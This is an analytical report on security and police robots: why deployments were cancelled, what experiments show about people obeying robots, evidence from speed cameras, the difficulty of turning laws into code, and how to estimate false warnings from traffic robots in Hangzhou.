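Security robots have patrolled American shopping centres, parks and car parks for about a decade, but many of the programmes didn't last. Proof News, a non-profit news organisation, found at least 21 deployments since 2015 by contacting contract holders and searching news articles. At least 13 had ended, according to *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, which it published jointly with 404 Media. Most of the cancellations involved robots from Knightscope, a Californian company that also had the most contracts.

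The list of 21 deployments is useful but far from complete. Undaunted told Urbanize Atlanta in May 2026 that it would soon have 90 robots working in Atlanta alone. Newspapers are more likely to cover a robot in a subway station than one behind a warehouse, and more likely to report a cancelled contract than a renewed one. A pilot can also end on schedule without having failed. The individual cases are more informative about what went wrong.

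San Antonio International Airport tested a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024. The robot struggled to scan badges, communicate and find its way around, and it didn't respond efficiently when a door alarm went off. The airport decided against a one-year lease, which would have cost $21,000, about half of an average guard's annual pay.

Dublin, Ohio, planned a two-year pilot of a Knightscope robot that patrolled a downtown park, but ended it in May 2026 after less than ten months. A city spokeswoman told 404 Media that the robot hadn't fully met the city's needs, hadn't identified any crimes and hadn't led to any tickets or arrests. The lack of arrests is weak evidence by itself about whether the robot deterred crime, since one would expect the same result whether it scared off every criminal or did nothing in a quiet park.

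Salem, Oregon, used three robots from the company Daxbot to deter trespassers in a downtown parking garage. The three-month pilot ended in April 2026, and the city said it had no more money for robot security. A police sergeant reported that complaints about the garage were "drastically down" since then, but he couldn't say whether this was a lasting effect of the patrols or the result of traffic-calming measures introduced at about the same time. The city had no similar garage to use as a comparison.

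At a business campus in Tempe, Arizona, a Daxbot ordered a man named Adam Pioth to leave. He outwitted it, and his video of the encounter went viral. Pioth kept going back to see the robots. After a while, he noticed that they no longer shouted at him and would only stop, look and move on slowly. Later they disappeared. His visits show how an order stops working once someone learns that nothing happens if they ignore it, though he is only one person and was enjoying himself.

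New York's police put a Knightscope robot in the Times Square subway station, then retired it when the pilot ended in February 2024. The city's inspector general for the police criticised them for not disclosing health and safety information about the robot (New York City Department of Investigation, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report*, 2024). The concern was reasonable, because in 2016 a Knightscope robot had rolled over a 16-month-old boy's foot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley.

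Knightscope has lost money every year since it started in 2013. It bought a firm of human security guards in 2026 and now plans to sell guards and robots together. Undaunted's growth also suggests that customers like having a person involved, although the company is less than two years old and its figures are self-reported. Undaunted charges $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year, for two robots and round-the-clock access to a monitoring centre. An average guard earns about $40,000 a year for roughly 40 hours a week, and staffing a post around the clock takes more than four guards. Even a fairly poor robot could be worth Undaunted's price if it prevented some crime.

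### Testing whether warnings deter anyone

Dinner claims that crime falls dramatically where his robots work, and one of his customers points out that 99.5% of his apartments are now occupied. Neither shows that the robots were responsible. Owners tend to buy security after a bad spell, and bad spells often end by themselves. Suppose a car dealership averages two thefts a year and installs a talking camera that has no effect. If thefts happen independently of each other, the dealership still has about a 40% chance of one theft or none in the following year, and the owner may well credit the camera.

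A reliable test would need many sites, with the order in which they got the warnings chosen at random. The system at each site could also switch at random between silence, a fixed recording and a personalised AI warning, to show whether the AI works better than the recording. Someone other than the vendor should count the intruders, including those on neighbouring properties, because thieves might only move next door. The test should also record how often the system threatened people who were allowed to be there, and last long enough for regular visitors to get used to the voice.

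No independent test of Verkada's system or SARA appears to exist. The closest evidence comes from railways, where trespassers are fairly easy to count. In a Finnish pilot, motion-detecting cameras triggered a loudspeaker at two places where people took an illegal path across the tracks. The message told them they were in a railway area illegally and should leave at once. About 18 people a day had been crossing at each place. *Prevention of railway trespassing by automatic sound warning* reports that trespassing fell by 44% at one and 18% at the other, or by roughly eight and three people a day.

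The pilot had no proper control sites, so a change in the weather or the season could explain part of the fall. RESTRAIL's *Video enforcement and sound warning* gives an uncertainty range of 6% to 30% for the weaker result, which doesn't account for such outside causes. The trial also lasted only about two months. The Belgian rail operator Infrabel uses a device that sounds an alarm and plays a spoken message when someone tries to cross a closed level crossing. Infrabel claims that the device deters half of potential offenders, a figure that the US Federal Railroad Administration repeats without describing how it was measured.

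An older American trial ran for longer, from 2001 to 2004. When a system on a railway bridge detected trespassers, it alerted a control room, and staff played a scripted announcement asking them to leave. *Effectiveness of surveillance technology for the prevention of suicides in public spaces*, a systematic review, reports 46 trespassing events in the first year, 18 in the second and 38 in the third. Compared with the first year, that was a fall of about 60% in the second year but only 17% in the third. The researchers thought some regular trespassers had stopped taking the warnings seriously because the police never came. News coverage of the project and of earlier deaths at the bridge may also have kept people away in the second year.

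The railway trials make it plausible that a loud spoken warning gets some people to leave, at least for a while. The trials used fixed messages, so they can't show whether it helps to mention details such as a red hoodie or to sound human. Verkada's practice of changing the voice might stop repeat visitors from recognising the system. But the trespassers on the bridge seem to have learned that nothing would happen if they ignored the warning, and a new voice wouldn't hide that.

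## Do people obey machines?

Few people have taken an order from a robot, so researchers stage the situation. Most borrow from experiments that Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran in the 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks. The volunteers didn't know that the shocks were fake and the other person was an actor. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter worked through a fixed list of prods, ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on."

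In the basic version, 65% of the volunteers went all the way to 450 volts. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching resource, reports that the rate ranged from 0% to 92.5% as Milgram varied conditions such as how close the victim was and whether the experimenter was present. Obedience rates depend on who gives the order, where they give it and what they tell people to do. This is also true of robots and explains some of the disagreement between the experiments.

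### Boring work under a robot

Most robot versions replace the shocks with a tedious task. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had volunteers at the University of Manitoba in Canada rename computer files by hand. The supervisor was either a human experimenter in a lab coat or Nao, a small, child-like robot that sat on a desk. The volunteers got a batch of 10 files, then 50, then 100, and so on up to 5,000, and didn't know how many batches there would be. The session ended after 80 minutes, or earlier if a volunteer objected five times despite the supervisor's prods.

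Under the human, 12 of 14 people (86%) stayed to the end, compared with 6 of 13 (46%) under the robot. The difference is only just statistically significant. The researchers told the volunteers twice that they could quit whenever they liked, according to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Some people argued with the robot and then reluctantly went back to renaming files.

*Can robots be managers, too?* (Young and Cormier, 2014) suggests that robots may eventually take on some of a manager's simpler tasks. More than half of the participants stopped working for the robot within 80 minutes, which would be a poor result for a supervisor, although few managers assign such pointless work.

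The volunteers may not have been obeying the robot. A researcher in the next room controlled it and improvised some of its replies, while the volunteers believed they were testing an advanced artificial intelligence. The team also noticed that people might see a person as the real authority behind the robot, so volunteers who kept working may have done so for the university researchers who had recruited them. Others may have assumed that a robot making such a strange request was broken, and people on a street could use the same excuse to ignore one.

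In *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (2016), Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues repeated the task with different machines. About 46% of people obeyed the small humanoid, 38% obeyed a disc-shaped robot like a vacuum cleaner, and 50% obeyed a computer server with lights and sounds. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body, or of whether people thought it was working by itself, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. Still, if a human shape strongly increased obedience, far fewer people should have obeyed the server.

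A Polish team used the same task with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot on a wheeled base. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a human. This gap is much smaller than the one in Manitoba and could be partly due to chance. Even with 100 people in each group, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if people were equally likely to obey either supervisor.

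People also worked more slowly for Pepper. SWPS University, where the team is based, reports an average of 82 seconds per file under the robot, with 224 files finished, and 23 seconds under the human, with 355 finished. These figures don't fit together as simple averages, because 224 files at 82 seconds each would take about five hours. A few very slow workers may have raised the average time. The file count, which was 37% lower under the robot, is probably the better measure.

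The largest comparison is *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring and colleagues, 2021). The researchers asked participants to find hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, with a coach either beside them or on a screen. Participants could ask to stop practising when they felt ready, and a made-up score indicated that they were already good enough to pass. The coach urged them to continue the first four times they asked. The researchers measured how long participants kept practising between their first and fifth requests to stop.

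| Coach | 60 civilians | 91 US Air Force cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Small humanoid robot | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified robot vacuum cleaner | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Large humanoid robot, about 1.8 metres tall | Not tested | 7.8 minutes |

In this study, the robots ran on a program, without a hidden operator, and gave the same prompts as the human coach. People kept practising for the human at least twice as long as for any of the robots. The cadets had military training but obeyed the robots no more than the civilians did. The differences between the robots could have been due to chance, so neither size nor a human shape seems to have helped much. Still, most people gave the robots some extra time, and in that time they spotted the vehicles about as accurately as those working for the human coach.

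### Orders to hurt someone

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) returned to Milgram's electric shock experiments. Twenty people took instructions from a professor and another 20 from a robot. An actor again played the person in the next room. For ethical reasons, the shock machine had only ten buttons, labelled up to 150 volts.

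Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* describes two groups of 20 people, one given orders by a professor and the other by a robot. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten buttons. The four who refused did so at the seventh, eighth or ninth button. The researchers concluded that people reacted the same way to the professor and the robot.

Groups of 20 are too small to support that conclusion. Because 18 people obeyed the professor, the difference would have been statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups, only if 11 or fewer had obeyed the robot. If 90% had obeyed the professor and 60% the robot, the result would still have been recorded as "no difference".

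If 90% of people in general would obey a professor in this experiment and only 70% would obey a robot, an experiment of this size would miss that difference about three times in four. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if fewer than roughly 47% would obey the robot. The results are compatible with a true difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction.

When nearly everyone completes a task, there is little room for one authority to get more obedience than another. The experiment shows that 18 of 20 people gave what they believed were painful shocks when a robot told them to. It is much weaker evidence that people obey robots as readily as they obey humans, and the results from boring tasks, where people had more reason to quit, suggest that they obey robots less.

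### Does it help if the robot is in charge?

Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat at the University of Toronto found that a robot called Pepper was less persuasive when it was in charge, in a test with 32 people. If people responded to robots as they do to police officers, a sign of authority such as a police cap should make a robot more persuasive. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes how volunteers answered memory questions and puzzles, heard a suggestion from Pepper, and then gave a final answer. For half of them, Pepper ran the whole experiment, and began by telling them to come in and sit down. For the others, Saunderson ran it and introduced Pepper as a helper.

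The robot persuaded both men and women about 60% of the time when it acted as a helper, but only about 25% of the time for men and 45% for women when it was in charge. This gap is weak evidence that the sexes respond differently, because if the groups were balanced, only about eight men and eight women would have met the robot in each role.

Saunderson thinks people accept an authority when they feel it shares their goals and trust it to achieve them, and that they do neither with a robot they have just met. But obeying a robot is different from changing an answer on its advice. The volunteers who resisted Pepper's suggestions had still come in and sat down when it asked, and they all finished the session.

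Other experiments give conflicting results on authority. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) reviews several. Sembroski and colleagues found that people were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter. Hou and colleagues put people in a team with a human and a robot, and found that whichever had authority influenced them more.

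People may accept a robot's authority when someone whose authority they already accept has visibly given it to the robot. If so, they would be more likely to obey a robot that works for the traffic police than one that runs a laboratory alone. Haring's results don't fit this idea well, because the experimenter introduced each coach and people still obeyed the robot coaches much less than the human one. Several of those volunteers complained that the coaches' feedback didn't help them learn. A robot may quickly lose the authority it was given if it seems incompetent.

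People may accept instructions from a robot more readily than punishment. Himavath Jois and Alan Wagner studied robots that penalised people during a task. According to McClurg's summary, people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot and may not accept that a robot has the authority to punish. A robot that moves from reminders to penalties could therefore lose people's cooperation when the penalties begin. This is one practical reason to leave penalties to officers, as Hangzhou does.

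### A robot guard at a real door

Siddharth Agrawal and Mary-Anne Williams of the University of Technology Sydney ran the experiment that most resembled an encounter on the street. On two Sunday afternoons they placed a PR2, a large robot with two arms, in front of an exit from a public building. It told people that the exit was closed and asked them to use another one 30 metres away. Nobody had been recruited in advance, so nobody was following a researcher's instructions, and people had enough room to walk around the robot and leave.

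At first the robot held a small sign and spoke in a low voice. Of the 37 people who met it, 29 (78%) used the other exit. In the main experiment the robot had no sign, but it raised its body and spread its arms if someone kept coming. This time 29 of 48 people (60%) obeyed. People rated the second version as more aggressive, but that doesn't seem to have made them more likely to obey. The drop could be due to chance, and removing the sign may also have contributed.

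The people who obeyed the robot didn't find it more frightening than those who walked past it did. Agrawal and Williams suspect that the people who obeyed trusted the robot more. But they may have obeyed simply because hearing that a door is closed is a reason to try another one, whoever says it. A recorded announcement or a larger sign might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't test either by itself.

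In Agrawal and Williams's 2018 study, people who obeyed a robot guard rated it 2.74 out of 5 for human-likeness, and those who didn't rated it 2.55, a difference that chance could easily produce. McClurg nevertheless credits the study with showing that people comply more with a guard they see as human-like.

### Height

Tall people tend to seem more authoritative, and the Hangzhou robot is taller than most people. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) tested whether height helps a robot that looks nothing like a person. Their robot was a silent table on wheels that drove up to seated students once they thought the experiment was over. It carried a tablet with an invitation to answer 300 questions for no reward. Twenty-two students met a 95 cm version and another 22 met a 132 cm version.

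The students answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short robot and 80.6 for the tall one, and reported more discomfort with the tall one. The result was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05), and nearly equal numbers of students picked up the tablet for each robot. The students were also free to refuse, because the robot was asking a favour rather than giving an order. The experiment suggests that a robot can get more help by seeming harmless, but a designer who wants it to look like a police officer would probably make it bigger.

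Neither the height experiment nor Haring's used a tall robot in a police uniform. A uniform might add authority that height alone doesn't.

### Following a robot that has already been wrong

People sometimes trust robots too much. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead each volunteer to a meeting room. For half of them, it made obvious mistakes on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an unfamiliar exit, although they could have left through the door they had come in by. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had watched it get lost.

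The team then tried stranger situations on a handful of people. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out. Science in Poland reports that most people followed it, but the researchers' summary says only that most didn't leave the way they had come in. Some stayed beside the robot and waited.

This result contrasts with the experiments in which half the volunteers defied a robot, perhaps because the situations were different. A volunteer renaming files doesn't need the robot's help to understand the task and has good reason to stop. A volunteer in a smoke-filled corridor has little information, little time and a robot that appears to have been put there for emergencies. Their behavior resembles automation bias, which also affects officials who review software's decisions. The volunteers in the corridor may also have guessed that the fire was staged and played along.

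Overtrust in a traffic robot could be more dangerous than defiance. A rider who ignores its reminder about a helmet is no worse off than without the robot, but a pedestrian who trusts its mistaken signal to cross may walk into moving traffic. Konrad Maj, one of the Polish researchers, has proposed that robots should warn people that they can make mistakes. That might reduce overtrust, but it would also give people a reason to disregard correct orders.

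### Obstruction without obedience

A machine can change what someone does without getting them to obey. McClurg studied an extreme case, in which 150 men from a university played a school shooter in virtual reality. Each had five minutes to shoot as many computer-controlled characters as possible in a replica of Columbine High School, where a mass shooting took place in 1999. Two simulated robots, one on each floor, were programmed to interfere. Some followed five metres behind the shooter, and others raced to where software predicted he would be in five seconds.

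There were 30 men in each condition.

| Robots' behaviour | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robots | 35.2 |
| Race ahead of the shooter | 32.1 |
| Race ahead, with siren and flashing lights | 29.2 |
| Follow behind, with siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 |
| Race ahead, with siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 |

The most intrusive robots cut the number of victims by 46.6%, and most of that reduction seems to have come from smoke. Adding smoke to the robots that raced ahead reduced the number of victims by about a third, while the siren and lights alone made too little difference to distinguish from chance. Among robots with smoke, the difference between racing ahead and following behind was also too small to distinguish from chance.

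None of this is evidence that people obey robots. The men tried throughout to shoot as many characters as they could, and the smoke made that harder whether or not they paid attention to the robot. In the enforcement chain, this is compulsion. A siren on a building site falls between a warning and compulsion, because it can make staying unpleasant but can't stop a determined thief.

The 46.6% figure also comes from ideal conditions. The robots had no sensor errors or delays, and the simulation assumed cameras could always locate the shooter. The players had no time to learn how to deal with the robots, and a real attacker might destroy one. The experiment also didn't measure how much smoke might slow people trying to escape. McClurg argues that the players resembled past attackers in how often and how accurately they fired, but the players knew nobody would get hurt.

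### From the laboratory to the street

Walking away from a machine's orders is easier on a street than in a laboratory. A volunteer who wants to stop renaming files has to say so, perhaps five times, in a room that belongs to the experimenters, whereas a cyclist can just keep pedalling. Even when Agrawal and Williams's robot guard stood directly in front of a door, about four in ten people ignored the more aggressive version to avoid a 30-metre detour.

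Other differences could make people on a street more obedient. The Hangzhou robot usually asks for something small that the law already requires, such as moving back half a metre, whereas the Manitoba volunteers had no duty to rename 5,000 files. A rider may also think that a camera is recording him or that an officer is nearby, while the volunteers knew that nothing would happen if they quit. Neither 46% nor any other laboratory figure is therefore a reliable estimate of the share of cyclists who obey.

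Novelty is a more serious problem, because the main experiments each measured people's reactions in a single session. Someone who rides past the same robot twice every working day would have met it about 200 times between the start of May and the end of September. Faber and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their effect lasts. The trespassers on the American railway bridge appear to have learned to ignore spoken warnings when no police came, and the man who outwitted a robot in Tempe kept coming back for fun. Familiarity might also help a robot if it builds up a record of being right, since Saunderson attributes some of Pepper's weakness to people not knowing it.

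The best available evidence on talking cameras comes from studies of robots and characters on screens. Haring and colleagues found that people kept practising for 15.6 minutes with a coach in the room and 11.7 minutes with one on live video, counting human and robot coaches together. The difference was borderline statistically significant. Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) found that people were more likely to follow a robot's odd instruction, such as throwing a book into a bin, when the robot was in the room than when it was on video.

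Machines can still influence people from a distance. Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) had either an animated character or a human on a video call ask people to do up to 18 increasingly embarrassing things, such as galloping like a horse. About 45% of people did all 18, whether the character or the human asked. Humans may lose some of their in-person advantage over robots when they appear on a screen. Haring's team recommended testing a coach that was only a voice, which has even less of a body than a character on a screen.

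No published field experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people obey humanoid police robots, or warnings written by a language model and played over a loudspeaker. The closest thing to field data is Hangzhou's count of the warnings its robots gave, which doesn't include how many people obeyed them.

The city could find out fairly cheaply whether riders obey the robot. People could watch recordings from separate cameras at a sample of junctions and count how many riders complied within, say, ten seconds of a warning. They would have to compare this with how many riders corrected themselves when the robot was present but silent, because some would move back behind the line anyway. They should also count cases with an officer in sight separately, since riders may then be obeying the officer.

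## What changes when a rule is enforced by software?

Software can check everyone who passes a camera, all day, against the same rule. An officer on a street corner has to look away to write a ticket and may be less attentive by the eighth hour. Cao Hui of SUPCON, which makes the Hangzhou robots, told Reuters that the robot can work steadily for long periods without getting tired. He wants people to get a timely reminder before a bad habit forms, instead of a punishment later.

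Software can also apply the same threshold to everyone. A speed camera measures all drivers the same way, whether they are polite, rude or friends with the police chief.

Automated enforcement also avoids roadside stops, because drivers get a notice in the post instead of being pulled over by police. Stops put officers and drivers next to moving traffic, and some end in violence. The New York Times found in 2021 that over five years American police had killed more than 400 drivers and passengers who had no gun or knife and weren't fleeing after a violent crime.

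### What speed cameras have achieved

The best evidence on automated enforcement comes from speed cameras, which many countries have used for decades. *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?*, a 2010 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covers 35 studies. All 28 studies that counted crashes found fewer after cameras were installed.

| Outcome | Range of reductions across studies |
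|---|---|
| Average speed, compared with control roads | 1–15% |
| Share of vehicles speeding, compared with control roads | 14–65% |
| All crashes near cameras | 8–49%, mostly 14–25% |
| Fatal and serious-injury crashes near cameras | 11–44% |
| Fatal and serious-injury crashes over wider areas | 17–58%, mostly 30–40% |

The reviewers rated the studies as moderate in quality at best. They didn't calculate an average effect, because the studies differed too much in methods and settings. None came from a low-income country. An earlier review by Pilkington and Kinra, *Effectiveness of speed cameras in preventing road traffic collisions and related casualties* (2005), found 14 observational studies and no randomised trials. It also found reductions throughout. Travelwest's summary of the review, *Effectiveness of speed cameras in preventing road traffic collisions & casualties*, lists falls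 of 17% to 71% in deaths at camera sites.

Councils tend to put cameras where there have recently been many crashes, so some of the later fall in crashes might have happened anyway. If 100 equally dangerous junctions each average four crashes a year, about five will have eight or more in a given year by chance. Crashes at those five will probably fall by about half the next year, even if the council installs cameras that have no effect. Comparing them with similar roads that have no cameras helps only if those roads have just had an equally bad year.

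The College of Policing's *Speed cameras* warns that councils sometimes introduced other safety measures at the same time as the cameras, and that studies didn't always report them. Those measures and chance could explain some of the largest reductions, but they are less likely to explain why all 28 studies found a fall. The College still estimates that the benefits of camera programmes are at least three times their costs.

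Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children and Toronto Metropolitan University also reported in 2025 that the share of drivers speeding in the city's school zones fell by 45% with cameras in place. They didn't measure injuries, so the result doesn't show how many children the cameras protected. Ontario's government still banned speed cameras throughout the province that November, after the premier had called them a cash grab.

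Talking robots may not work as well as speed cameras. A speed camera leads to a fine, whereas a Hangzhou robot usually gives only a reminder. Speeding is also easier to identify than a missing helmet, because the camera only has to compare two numbers, while the robot has to tell a dark helmet from dark hair.

### Fines for one household in seven

Fresno, California, tested what happens when a city detects nearly every violation of its watering rules. The rules limited when households could water their gardens, but inspectors rarely caught anyone. In a three-month experiment, the city randomly chose some households for automated enforcement. Software checked their smart water meters, and the city fined them if they watered at the wrong time.

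The share of households that received a fine rose from 0.1% to 14.3%. Violations fell by 17% and summer water use by about 3%. The city chose the households at random, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than most of the speed-camera studies provide.

Complaints rose more than tenfold, and the city dropped the scheme. A household whose sprinkler timer was an hour out might have broken the rule for years without hearing from anyone. The council that wrote the rule probably didn't expect to fine one household in seven, and might have written it differently if it had.

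### One speed limit, 52 programs

Before software can enforce a rule, a programmer has to settle the details that a legislature can leave slightly vague for officers and courts to fill in.

In an experiment described in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues gave 52 programmers speed data from an hour-long commute in a Toyota Prius and the route's speed limits. Each programmer worked alone on a program to find violations and issue mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US Army's academy, and had two weeks to do the work.

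One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) explains that following the letter means ticketing every violation, while following the intent allows a program to tolerate minor ones. A third group received a spoken briefing and a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, an article on an Oxford University blog, describes programs written by students that issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The strictest programs could give an ordinary driver more than 500 tickets in an hour. Programs from the letter-of-the-law group were especially likely to issue far more tickets than an officer would. The route had at most two police cars on any given day, and often none.

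The programmers disagreed about what counts as one offence. Suppose a sensor records a car's speed once a second. The driver does 33 mph in a 30 mph zone for ten minutes, except for one second in the middle when the car slows to 29. This could count as one offence or two.

| Programmer's reading of the rule | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit is an offence | 599 |
| Every unbroken stretch above the limit is an offence | 2 |
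| A driver can get only one ticket per trip | 1 |
| A driver must exceed the limit by more than 5 miles an hour | 0 |

None of these interpretations is absurd. An officer who took one measurement with a speed gun and pulled the car over rarely had to choose between them. The researchers concluded that results like these can vary widely unless lawmakers or police specify the software carefully and test it thoroughly.

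The programmers were students with no legal training, so a team with a lawyer might do much better. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of American bankruptcy law into a program that advises people about their debts. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and the other six each paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student.

The law dealt with debts from fraud, child support and similar family obligations, and student loans. A correct program would consider each type separately, since someone could have all three. Only two of the 15 programs did this, one from each kind of team. Several teams thought people could get rid of debts from fraud by enrolling in school.

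The statute also lets people cancel student loans that would cause "undue hardship", a phrase courts interpret case by case. None of the teams of computer scientists recognised the phrase as ambiguous. All six teams with law students did, but five replaced it with strict fixed rules because they wanted something a computer could apply. Their programs therefore tended to make the law look harsher than it is.

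The samples, with one success in six and one in nine, are too small to show that lawyers make no difference. The teams were also students working quickly on an advice tool, and no agency checked their work. More worryingly, they didn't notice their mistakes. The law students often left the testing to their partners, who could check that the program ran but not that it stated the law correctly. Escher and colleagues connect such errors with real failures such as Robodebt, an Australian scheme that charged welfare recipients for debts they didn't owe.

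Programmers already fill gaps in some laws that computers enforce. Lorries in Europe carry tachographs, devices that record how long a driver has been driving or resting. If a lorry moves for 20 seconds and then stops, the software has to record that minute either as driving or as something else. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) found that the regulation on tachographs was often unclear, so programmers had to decide what was legal. It argues that laws like this should be as precise as mathematics, and considers making the software itself the official law. That would make the rule definite, but few lorry drivers could read the code.

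### What officers' discretion does

Police officers rarely enforce speed limits strictly. Ars Technica reports that most American officers allow drivers to go 5 to 10 miles an hour over the limit before they consider a ticket. Some tolerance is reasonable because drivers can speed unintentionally. In the experiment by Shay and colleagues, the car exceeded the limit on hills even with the cruise control set to the limit.

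Software can include a tolerance too. Some Czech police forces set their automated system to send a ticket only when a car is more than 14 km/h over the limit. Everyone gets the same leeway, although drivers who learn the threshold may start treating it as the real limit.

Other reasons for leniency are harder to program. A driver may speed to get an injured passenger to hospital or cross a solid line to avoid a fallen tree. A sensor can also record a fact that is misleading out of context. For example, a car that slides through a stop sign on snow might record that it stopped, because its wheels had stopped turning. An officer who saw it would understand what had happened. Hartzog told Ars Technica that designers have to build all of an automated system's enforcement decisions in beforehand, so they have to predict different circumstances. Whatever the moral value of mercy, an enforcer that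 can't consider excuses will punish some people whom the law would have excused.

The main objection to discretion is that officers don't apply it equally. In Florida, officers can reduce a speeding fine by writing down a lower speed than they measured. Nearly a third of the state's speeding tickets are for exactly 9 miles an hour over the limit, just below the point where the fine rises. Economists who studied the Florida Highway Patrol reported in 2021 that minority drivers were less likely than white drivers to get this discount. A camera that fined everyone at their measured speed would end the difference by removing the discount for everyone. A fixed tolerance would also treat drivers equally, without raising fines as much.

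Equal treatment by each machine doesn't guarantee equal treatment by the police. Isaacs and colleagues warn that police could add to inequality through their choice of where to send robots. If a city puts ten robots in a poor district and none in a rich one, the robots could apply the helmet rule identically to everyone they check, and nearly all the warnings would still go to people in the poor district.

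The software may also make more mistakes about some groups than others. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites audits in which software for detecting people was more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. A robot that fails to detect a child breaking a rule won't give a warning, and it could also run into the child. A police force that advertises equal treatment should publish error rates for different groups, not just an overall accuracy figure.

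### How many warnings are wrong?

Suppose 5% of riders break a rule, and the software correctly classifies 95% of violators and 95% of other riders. For every 1,000 riders, it would give 47.5 correct warnings and 47.5 false ones. The 5% violation rate is an assumption, not a figure from Hangzhou.

The general formula for the share of warnings that are false is

(1 − v)f / [(1 − v)f + vd],

where v is the share of riders who break the rule, d is the share of violators the software detects and f is the share of law-abiding riders it wrongly flags. With d at 95% and f at 5%, the result depends heavily on v.

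| Riders breaking the rule | Correct warnings per 1,000 riders | False warnings per 1,000 riders | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| 3% | 28.5 | 48.5 | 63% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 5% |

A robot that reduces violations therefore gives a higher proportion of false warnings. The 40% fall that SUPCON claims for some violations would cut a violation rate of 5% to 3%, and the share of warnings that are false would rise from 50% to 63% with no change in the software.

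SUPCON's figure of more than 95% accuracy could mean that at least 95% of the robots' roughly 170,000 warnings were correct, so no more than about 8,500 were wrong. It could also mean that the software correctly classified 95% of violators and 95% of other riders. At the assumed violation rate of 5%, about 85,000 warnings would have been wrong.

A third reading is the share of all riders the software classifies correctly. This would be a poor measure of a robot's usefulness, because if 5% of riders broke the rule, a robot that never warned anyone would score 95%.

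The rate of warnings gives some reason to doubt the figure of 85,000. Each robot has averaged about 12 warnings an hour. If the robots warned 9.5% of the riders they checked, as in the example, each would be checking only about 126 riders an hour, and a busy junction in Hangzhou probably has many more. Either the robots check only some of the riders, or they warn a much smaller share than in the example. A smaller share could mean fewer false alarms, but it could also mean that the robots miss many violations.

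SUPCON or the police could largely settle the question by having independent reviewers watch recordings of 1,000 randomly chosen warnings. A sample of that size would give the share of false warnings to within about 3 percentage points. The reviewers would also need to watch a random sample of riders who received no warning to find out how many violations the software missed.

False reminders are mostly an annoyance, but if the police relied on the same software to issue fines, 8,500 mistakes would be a serious problem and 85,000 would be a scandal.

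### Why three reminders don't remove the error

Reminding a rider three times before making a record could guard against mistakes if the errors are independent. If each check had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a law-abiding rider, the chance of three mistakes in a row would then be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000.

But the checks aren't independent. If the software mistakes a rider's dark helmet for hair, it will probably make the same mistake a few seconds later, because the helmet, the light and the camera are the same. Repeating the check only helps with errors that have temporary causes, such as a passing bus blocking the view.

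Azeem and colleagues mention a similar problem with airport security systems, which have incorrectly flagged trans people's bodies as potential threats. A second scan won't help if the system wasn't designed for the passenger's body.

Repeated reminders can even increase the share of false accusations, because only real violators can respond by correcting their behavior. Suppose everyone in the example stays at the junction after the 47.5 correct and 47.5 false warnings. If 60% of the real violators correct themselves after a reminder, 19 are left with a record. If 38 of the false warnings have lasting causes, such as a dark helmet, and the others disappear on a second look, 38 innocent riders also get a record. Two-thirds of the records are then false, up from half of the original warnings.

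The 38 and the 60% are made-up figures, and the true result could be much better. But the calculation shows that a 5% rate of false warnings at the start doesn't imply a 5% rate of false records at the end. The police would have to measure the rate of false records separately.

A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence. A camera on the other side of the road might get a clear view of the helmet's edge or strap. Two cameras that run the same software could still make the same mistake, especially if its makers trained it on few pictures of that kind of helmet.

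### Robots run on language models

Most of the errors so far have been in what a sensor detects or how a programmer interprets a rule. Language models can add another kind, because they can pick up prejudices from their training text.

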